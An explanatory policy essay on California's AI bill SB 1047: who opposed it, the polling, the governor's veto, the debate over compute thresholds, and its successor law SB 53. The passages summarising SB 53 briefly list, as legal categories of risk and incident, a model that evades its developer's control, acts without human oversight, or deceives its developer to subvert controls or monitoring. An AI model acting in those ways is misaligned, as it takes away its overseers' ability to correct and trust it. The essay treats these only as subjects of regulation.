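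On August 15, eight of California's 40 House Democrats asked Newsom in a letter to veto the bill if it passed. They were Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Pelosi did not sign the letter but called the bill "more harmful than helpful" in her own statement, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, usually an ally of Wiener, wanted more work done on the bill first. Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* lists one Republican, Representative Jay Obernolte, among the members of Congress who called for a veto.

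The opponents' judgments were less independent than their number suggests. Many repeated the same few arguments, and some cited other opponents. OpenAI's letter quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might not release models in California and also cited Pelosi. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter and a statement by Khanna.

### Objections to this bill and objections to any bill

Some opponents wanted changes to the bill, others wanted no state law on the subject, and a few seemed to reject any regulation of AI to prevent catastrophes. The August amendments help distinguish these groups, because someone who objects only to particular provisions should become less hostile when legislators remove them.

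Anthropic changed its position after the bill was amended, but the Chamber of Commerce did not, and its reasons had never depended much on the details. In April, CalChamber (2024) had already treated AI safety as a federal matter. On August 23, four days after the amended text appeared, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill, and asked for a national approach. In its veto request of September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still complained of "unrealistic guarantees" and of liability "regardless of culpability", although the bill by then required only reasonable care.

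Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, feared that a developer who had tested properly could be liable for someone else's changes to its model. But he told Roll Call that Mozilla was "not against there being AI regulation, just the opposite", and that California could lead on it (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reprinted a statement in which Khanna also agreed "wholeheartedly" on the need for legislation. But he thought this bill would be ineffective and would punish small businesses, and he wanted to begin with clear labels on AI-generated material.

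The eight groups raised a broader objection in their joint letter, which NetChoice (2024), one of the signers, published. They acknowledged that supporters had amended the bill in good faith but held that its basic problem remained, because it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Andrew Ng made the same objection, which would apply equally to a federal law and to nearly everything in SB 1047, from the safety protocol to the audits. After the veto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", which suggests that he objected to more than the bill's drafting.

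| Opponent or critic | Objected to this text | Objected to any state law | Objected to any law on catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, less after August | No | No |
| Mozilla | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | Hardly | Yes | No |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lofgren and Eshoo | Yes | Yes | Until the evidence improved |
| NetChoice and its co-signers | Yes | Yes, if it regulated development | Yes, if it regulated development |
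| Andreessen | Yes | Apparently | Apparently |

### Should California have left this to Washington?

OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but thought states should not be the ones to enforce it. In the August 21 letter, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, and that the experts on them work for federal bodies such as the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the US AI Safety Institute (OpenAI, 2024). If states competed for those scarce experts, he argued, every agency would have fewer. He also said a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. OpenAI did see a role for states in other matters, such as bias in hiring, deepfakes, and building data centers and power plants.

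Wiener replied the same day that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models, it objected to a state running such a system and did not explain what was wrong with the duties. A release from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), answered the security argument with endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense.

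The argument about expertise has some merit. A state court might have had to decide whether a company had properly tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, and the best evidence might have been classified. But developers, not California, would have run those tests, and the state's guidance could have drawn on federal work. Anthropic suggested this to Newsom, noting that the federal AI Safety Institute would probably issue voluntary guidance that California could use.

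Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that federal law might be best in theory, but drew the opposite conclusion because it expected Congress would not act in time. It thought models could enable serious misuse in as little as one to three years. Bengio and colleagues also cited gridlock in Congress. They added that federal agencies could do less without new legislation because the Supreme Court had just ended "Chevron deference", under which judges usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Wiener told the Los Angeles Times that he would welcome a strong federal law even if it displaced his own.

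OpenAI's examples of federal progress did not answer the objection. OpenAI said the three bills it endorsed would give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, widen access to research computing, and improve AI education. None of these measures would require developers to test their models or withhold dangerous ones. OpenAI was asking California to give up a binding law and rely on voluntary commitments, an executive order and the hope of something stronger.

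Later events have supported the people who doubted that Congress would act. The executive order is no longer in force, and the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law when Mission Local looked back at the dispute in 2026. Khanna and Lofgren told the newspaper that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still preferred federal regulation and wanted an institute that would regulate reinforcement learning. OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, had begun calling for a stronger state law.

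### Why Democrats opposed a Democrat's bill

Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which oversees federal AI research. In an August 7 letter to Wiener, which the committee's Democrats published, she said she rarely commented on state legislation but felt obliged to because the bill was moving so fast. She argued that nobody yet had reliable tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm. She also thought the bill neglected harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes, in favor of hypothetical ones. She supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections.

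Anthropic agreed that the science of testing was immature, and took this as a reason not to prescribe particular methods. But it thought the bill would push companies to develop that science, because a court would look at the quality of their protocols after a disaster. Lofgren's argument would be decisive against a law that specified which tests to run, but it is less convincing against one that let each developer choose. Waiting for mature tests also has a drawback if companies have little reason to build them.

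On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again, this time to the Assembly's speaker, in a letter also published by the House Science Committee Democrats. They praised the amendments, especially the new public reporting, but still opposed the bill. They argued that the way to prevent biological or nuclear attacks was to control the physical materials and equipment, and that California's rules would achieve little because a developer could release an open model in another state and Californians could download it. Physical controls are a good idea with or without SB 1047, but they don't prevent cyberattacks on a power grid. And a company that did business in California would still have been covered by the bill if it released its model from Texas.

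The two representatives had fought to protect California's privacy and clean air laws from federal preemption, so they also had to explain why they wanted the state to stand aside on AI. They wrote that sometimes "the federal interest is substantial" and states should defer. Their reasons for treating AI as such a case included the need to negotiate with other countries, but air pollution also crosses borders. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, found it surprising that members of a gridlocked Congress would try to obstruct a state.

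Pelosi had once taken the other side of the argument. In 2018 she appeared with Wiener to support his state bill on net neutrality, which stops internet providers from favoring some traffic. In *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill* (2018), she praised his "great leadership". A fair explanation for the difference is that the Trump administration had just repealed the federal net neutrality rules, while in 2024 the Biden administration was still adding to its AI policy. Politico reported a less flattering explanation, that Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's own seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". Wiener did run for the seat in 2026, though against Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor.

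After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the California members of Congress who had sought the veto to pass the parts of the bill they liked as federal law, starting with whistleblower protection, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*. The argument over federal and state roles resumed in 2025, when Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Doris Matsui's office published an objection from California House members that described the states as "laboratories of democracy".

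### Anthropic's half-endorsement

In a letter of August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was "not certain of this". He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, though news reports often counted Anthropic as a supporter. He said companies like Anthropic could manage the burden and that the bill largely exempted smaller ones.

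Anthropic thought the bill's greatest benefit would be making companies more honest about their safety practices. Several leading companies already had safety policies, but some of these policies were vague, other companies had none, and no specific rule stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. Amodei argued that requiring companies to publish their policies would not be enough, because a company could publish a very weak one and face only public disapproval. He also wanted a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes.

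He also blamed the bill's supporters for part of the opposition. He thought they had paid too little attention to collateral damage until very late, and that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit all regulation of catastrophic risk. The amendments support him on timing, since two of the changes that mattered most to startups came only in August.

### What the polls measured

Both sides claimed that the public agreed with them. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants to slow AI development, ran three polls that found large majorities for the bill. A poll by the firm Bold Decision found more opposition than support.

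| Dates (2024) | Pollster or sponsor | Sample | What the question presented | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | David Binder Research | 800 likely California voters | Safety duties, with no opposing argument | 77% | Not given |
| July 9 | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| August 4–5 | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | The bill "as currently written" | 65% | 25% |
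| August 9–12 | Bold Decision | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines on startups and lost jobs | 28% | 46% |
| September 11–13 | YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 US voters | Whether Newsom should sign | 80% | Not given |
| September 13–14 | AIPI, with critic Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | Jointly written arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

In early August, support for the bill led opposition by 40 points in AIPI's *Poll*, but less than a week later it trailed by 18 points in a Bold Decision poll. Sampling error was under five points in each poll, so it cannot explain the 58-point gap.

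*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the Bold Decision poll's questions in full. Respondents first read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, a very large figure for a state that had about 18 million jobs in total. They then read that SB 1047 could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules could drive companies away. The question did not mention safety tests, weapons or cyberattacks.

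The poll's description of the fines was misleading, because only the developer of a very expensive model could have owed that much. Rosenblatt's memo does not name a client, but the California Chamber of Commerce defended the poll to The American Prospect, saying that the question came directly from the bill's language. The penalties in the question did come from the bill, but the reference to small startups did not.

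The supporters' questions had faults too. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a law that required "reasonable safeguards" against catastrophes, and gave no reason why anyone might object. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) included the opposing side, but it described opponents as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made opponents sound unreasonable. Even after reading about the bill, 34 percent of AIPI's respondents were unsure whether Newsom should sign it.

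The September poll is the most useful because AIPI made the questions fairer by writing them with Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill. This time the questions included the opponents' argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* still reported a 37-point lead for the bill. The lead narrowed but did not disappear as the same people heard more. They favored the supporters' arguments by 54 to 28 percent, and after reading which public figures and organizations were on each side, they favored the supporters by 48 to 33 percent.

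Support barely changed between the August and September polls, even though legislators rewrote much of the bill in between. In August, 56 percent wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, which the amendments abolished. Most respondents were probably judging the general idea that powerful AI needs safety rules, so their answers are not evidence that they preferred a $100 million threshold to some other one.

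Wording also affected whether respondents favored federal or state regulation. Bold Decision asked which level of government was best placed to handle AI safety, and 51 percent chose federal while 25 percent chose state. When AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress remained inactive, 47 percent wanted the state to take the lead and 34 percent wanted only federal regulation. The same person could give the most common answer to both questions. A later poll, in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, included the option of both levels together, and 73 percent chose it.

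The sponsors attributed the gap between public opinion and the political fight to money. Teri Olle, the California director of Economic Security Project Action, said a few wealthy companies had mounted a "multi-million dollar campaign" against the bill, but the group gave no source for the figure. The figure is hard to check against California's lobbying reports, because organizations report their total for each quarter and the bills they lobbied on, but not the amount spent on each bill.

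### Reading the line-up

Lofgren and Eshoo shared the worry about entrenched incumbents and added that the few regulated firms might come to control their regulator. Large companies that expected this would have had a reason to support the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Their opposition is some evidence against the theory, although a company may oppose a rule that raises its costs even when the rule would hurt smaller rivals more.

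The companies that SB 1047 was meant to restrain would bear its costs and could be expected to oppose it, so their opposition is not evidence that the bill was badly targeted. Opposition from many small companies is harder to explain if the bill did not apply to them. But some feared losing access to other companies' models, and people at others had heard that they could go to prison.

Anthropic's opinion deserves more weight than most because it expected to have to comply with the requirements it called feasible. But it already had a written safety policy, so complying would have taken it less work than it would have taken a competitor starting from nothing. In its letter, Anthropic also largely assumed that the bill was right to focus on expensive models, which Newsom questioned.

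## The governor's veto and whether size measures danger

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, a day before his deadline. Newsom (2024) wrote in his message to the State Senate that the key question was whether to regulate AI models by the cost and computing needed to develop them or by their actual risks. He thought it was wrong to base the bill on cost and computing. He didn't mention startups, open models or prison, the subjects of the opponents' best-known complaints.

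His reasons need separate answers:

- Smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, or more so.
- A law that covered only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.
- The bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
- It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.
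- Regulation should be based on evidence about where AI is heading, and should keep pace with it.

Newsom also agreed with much of Wiener's case. He said the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, that California had no role where AI affected national security. He thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He and Wiener still disagreed about which models to cover and how much evidence to require before regulating them.

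### Too narrow and too broad

Newsom faulted the bill both for leaving out small models and for burdening large ones that did harmless work. Many supporters did not believe these were his real reasons. Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected their reactions. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether a single person in California thought Newsom had really vetoed the bill for not being comprehensive enough. The policy researcher Miles Brundage noted that Newsom was criticizing an exemption intended to protect small companies, while Pelosi thanked him for helping small entrepreneurs.

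The two complaints are consistent, however, if size is the wrong thing to measure. A bad medical test can likewise miss sick patients and alarm healthy ones.

| | Risky work, such as running an electrical grid | Routine work, such as customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Model above the bill's thresholds | Covered | Covered, which Newsom thought too strict |
| Smaller model | Not covered, which Newsom thought too lax | Not covered |

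A law based on how a model is used, instead of its size, would correct both errors. But it would classify models by what law-abiding customers use them for, and SB 1047's supporters were worried about people who would use them to cause harm. For example, a model that a company uses to answer questions about refunds may also be able to help someone attack the power grid.

In reply to the "basic functions" complaint, Mowshowitz said that the bill did not restrict functions, only the release of unsafe models. This is nearly right. A retailer using a covered model for customer service would have had no duties as a developer, but the company that trained the model would have had to run tests and undergo annual audits even if all its customers were retailers. Those duties would be excessive if the company could limit the model to customer service. It usually can't do that with a general model that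 it sells to the public, and it can't do it at all once it has published the weights.

### Could rules about uses have done the job?

If California had required every hospital, bank and power company to test an AI system before relying on it, the tests might have caught a program that misses tumors or unfairly rejects loan applications. The requirement would have done very little to stop someone from using a chatbot to plan a biological attack, because a person willing to commit mass murder would ignore it. The companies that build and supply the model have a much better chance of preventing such an attack.

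Mowshowitz therefore thought that use-based rules would fail against catastrophes. He also expected them to be harder on small companies, since every business that deployed AI would face a growing list of requirements. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, shared this second worry. He pointed out that one of Newsom's orders already required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI. Far more companies use AI than train frontier models, so a law about uses would probably burden more of them, even if it required less of each.

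Rules about uses are still the better tool for many ordinary harms. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that lawmakers should address discrimination in hiring, education and public services through rules for those applications, usually without regard to a model's size. They cited the European Union's AI Act, which combines the two approaches. It bans some uses, sets requirements for other risky ones, and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk".

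A company can rebut that European presumption by showing that its model poses no such risk. SB 1047 had a somewhat similar provision, the limited duty exemption, until legislators removed it in June 2024. After that, the developer of a large model could not avoid the bill's duties by proving the model harmless. Newsom's complaint that the bill was too broad is more convincing on this point than on basic functions.

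### Compute as a first filter

A law can use computing power to decide which models to check for actual risk, though Newsom presented the two as alternatives. Heim and Koessler argued for this use in 2024. More training compute tends to make a model better at predicting its data, better prediction tends to bring greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk. Each of these relationships is imperfect, so they called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. For example, if each had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

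They defended compute as a filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, since a developer that cuts its training compute will usually get a weaker model. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to danger, but nobody can test a model before it exists. They concluded that compute should determine which models to examine, and that test results should determine most of the safeguards.

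SB 1047 largely worked this way. Its thresholds determined who had to write a protocol and run tests, while the ban on release depended on the risk the model posed. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a direct reply to Newsom, added that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be a "death knell" for many startups. If a full set of tests costs $200,000, testing 1,000 models costs $200 million, and testing only the ten largest costs $2 million.

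Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail" because better data and training methods were letting small models beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters. Hooker also argued that researchers were bad at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number.

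The examples of small models outperforming larger ones are weaker evidence than they seem. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on less, so parameter count is not a measure of training compute. BLOOM was also an old model, nowhere near the frontier in 2024. Transformer replied that the best language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Hooker's complaint about the choice of number is harder to answer. SB 1047 took its figure from Biden's order, and the main argument for that figure was that it lay just above the compute used to train existing models.

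Hooker suggested a threshold that would adjust to cover a fixed top percentage of each year's models, along with an index combining several measures of risk. This would satisfy Newsom's wish for rules that keep pace with the technology. But a company starting to train a model in March can't know whether it will be in the top 1 percent by December, so lawmakers would struggle to impose duties that apply from the start of training.

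### Small models since the veto

In 2024 both sides were mostly predicting. Later evidence supports Newsom's claim that small models could become very capable, but it is less useful for judging whether they are dangerous.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. It scored close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for R1's base model at about $5.6 million, one-eighteenth of SB 1047's dollar threshold. That figure excluded earlier experiments, which the bill did not clearly count either.

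Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimated how far longer reasoning can make up for less training. By his rule of thumb, using ten times as much compute to answer a question improves performance about as much as using five times as much compute in training. Using 10,000 times the usual compute on a problem is then equivalent to about 600 times as much training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 operations should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26.

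Ord acknowledged that many methods stop improving long before a 10,000-fold increase. The gains are also largest on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Hacking probably fits that description better than biology, because an attacker can quickly see whether an intrusion worked.

Leading companies have also sometimes improved their models without using more compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on a range of tests. If GPT-5 took less than 10^26 operations, SB 1047 would not have covered one of the best-known models of 2025.

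The report estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a much wider range, from three to 60. The table applies these rates to an ability that first required 10^26 operations.

| Yearly reduction in compute | Operations needed two years later | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | $35 million |
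| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | $15 million |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | $39,000 |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match the original model two years later without being covered. Compute therefore predicts reasonably well where a dangerous ability will first appear, but poorly who will have it later. Transformer deliberately did not address how to deal with that spread.

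Newsom did not mention that the bill let a state agency update the compute threshold every year. This partly met his demand for adaptability, but the agency still could not have covered any of the cheaper models in the table, because the $100 million floor was fixed. A fixed threshold also covers more models as companies spend more on training, even while it misses cheaper ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

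The cost of running models has fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the cost of reaching a given test score fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gave a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

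Because these are not training costs, their fall can't by itself move a model below SB 1047's thresholds. It does weaken a practical limit on Ord's scenario, which is that few people can afford 10,000 times the usual computing. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the drop would cancel that extra cost in about three and a half years. It would probably take longer, because Roodman and Bye found that prices for a given level of performance fall more slowly over time.

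A developer can also train a small model on a large model's output, a technique called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it among the ways to get similar abilities while staying below a threshold. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ashwinee Panda thought Newsom's warning "remarkably prescient" for this reason.

SB 1047 partly addressed distillation. A distilled model would have had its own weights, so it probably would not have counted as a derivative of the large model it learned from. But the large model's developer would have had to consider whether someone could use that model to build another dangerous one. The bill could therefore have affected some small models indirectly, as long as the large model was covered and its developer was subject to California law.

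The best example for Newsom's argument comes from biology. Heim and Koessler reported that specialized biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. SB 1047 copied the general figure but not the biological one. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^23 operations cost about $139,000, so a model just above the order's biological threshold would have fallen far below the bill's threshold.

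*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that biological models can now generate proteins, genes and genome-scale sequences. The risk also depends on the user's expertise, intentions and access to a laboratory. A tool that designs proteins is of little use to someone who can't grow a virus, but a general chatbot might teach that person how to grow one. A law therefore needs to deal with both kinds of model. Heim and Koessler doubted that a compute threshold would work well for biological tools, because many groups could exceed a low one. Controls on companies that make DNA to order might work better.

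The gap in biology is a good reason to pass a second law, but not a reason to leave the largest general models alone. Newsom also warned about a false sense of security, but he gave no evidence that a partial law would make people complacent. In the same message, he cited more than a dozen bills he had signed on specific AI risks, each of which was also partial.

### How much evidence should come first?

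Newsom said regulation should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and contrasted SB 1047 with federal work on "demonstrable risks". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quoted his veto as an example of demanding evidence that might require regulation to produce. They distinguished limits on what developers may do with AI from procedural rules about how they do it, such as requirements to assess risks and report incidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone limits, but it is also a reason to adopt procedural rules, because they give the government information about what is happening.

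Most of SB 1047's duties were procedural. The important exception was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so their argument supports the protocols and incident reports better than it supports the ban. They also thought that if a threshold caught too many companies, procedural rules would only create a little extra paperwork, which seems too optimistic for a bill that required annual audits.

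Their main point is still persuasive when the aim is to prevent a disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Newsom accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe, so he needed another kind of evidence. The obvious source is tests of new models, which SB 1047 would have required companies to run.

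### Other explanations of the veto

Twelve days before the veto, Newsom had described his concerns differently. Fortune (2024) reported that at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) also quoted him as saying of AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." His veto message mentioned harm to innovation only briefly.

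Mowshowitz found it absurd that Newsom vetoed the bill for exempting small developers after fearing it would hurt them. He thought the real reasons were some mixture of concern for the industry, lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions. He also argued that investors did not regard the bill as a serious threat. On the day of the Dreamforce remarks, the odds of Newsom signing it fell from 46 to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket, but technology stocks barely moved, and they did not react noticeably to the veto either. This is some evidence against a large effect on companies such as Nvidia, but little evidence about the effect on startups or open models.

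Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry". The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that Facebook and Google had spent nearly $800,000 on state lobbying in the first half of the year, though that total also covered dozens of other policies. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child.

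These connections show that the industry had access to Newsom, but they don't show that it bought the veto. He had signed bills that technology companies opposed, including one that year restricting "addictive feeds" for children. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, which had fought that bill, told the newspaper that he did not consider Newsom too close to the industry.

The evidence about ambition is weaker. KQED's *California Blinks* reported that some people wondered whether Newsom wanted to avoid antagonizing wealthy people in AI, but it named nobody with direct knowledge. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested a simpler reason, that a veto may have seemed safer because few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the industry and so many people were warning of harm. Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that his view of the bill could depend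 on who had last called him.

Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was moving through the legislature. If that is right, Newsom never asked him to cover small models or add rules about uses, even though legislators amended the bill ten times. That silence and Newsom's Dreamforce remarks suggest that he was more concerned about innovation than interested in a broader law. In a statement after the veto, Wiener said the decision left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers.

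## SB 53 and the move from duty to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise California on regulating frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who headed the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. The Governor of California (2025) released the group's final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on June 17, 2025. Wiener based SB 53 on the report, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

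The experts called their approach "trust but verify". Companies know much more than the government about what their models can do, so the state would make them disclose what they knew and have outsiders check it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, compared the experts' recommendations with the bill. The experts wanted companies to explain their risks and safety measures publicly, and cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. They also favored protecting whistleblowers and combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. All of these recommendations became law in some form.

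The group thought compute thresholds worked best as an "initial filter" for finding companies that might need closer scrutiny. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it selected models by cost and computing power, but SB 53, which he signed, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

Legislators left independent assessment out of SB 53. The experts had argued that disclosure can reveal only what developers know, and that outside evaluators are more numerous, more varied and free of commercial ties. They cited energy companies whose internal simulations had predicted serious harms, and thought outside review could have helped policymakers limit them.

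### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, a point SB 1047 had left unclear.

The law has no minimum training cost, but a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough of its own computing power to pass the threshold. A startup that downloads a huge open-weight model and spends $1 million fine-tuning it therefore has no duties under the law.

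Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, respect whistleblowers' rights and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the state would need some other law to punish a smaller one for ignoring these duties.

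The revenue threshold largely addresses the worry about startups that hope to become the next Anthropic, because they can train a $200 million model before the full duties apply to them. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A lab that had raised $3 billion and trained one of the world's most powerful models, but had almost no revenue, would not have to write a safety framework.

### What developers have to do

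A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The law lets each company decide what its approach will be. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, along with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

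With each new frontier model, the company must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put this in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with new models. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It can redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security, among other reasons. It must keep the full versions for five years, but SB 53, unlike SB 1047, doesn't expressly let the Attorney General demand them.

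A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model by its developer will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

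- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, either in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained general-purpose model). It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

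The second item in the definition seems to exclude an attack on a power grid if a criminal group directs the model step by step, because humans are supervising it. This holds however much damage the attack does. SB 1047 would have counted such an attack if the damage reached $500 million.

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

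- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorized modification or exfiltration (copying them out), that results in death or bodily injury
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it

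If foreign spies stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the first item in SB 53 would not require its developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. SB 1047 would have treated the theft itself as a reportable incident.

The law also prohibits retaliation against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. In court, once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to those who use it.

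SB 53 also revived CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. A 14-member consortium would send the legislature a plan by January 1, 2027, but only if the state funds the work.

### The two laws compared

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the most controversial parts of SB 1047 that legislators left out in 2025, including the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the annual audits.

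| | SB 1047 (final text, vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
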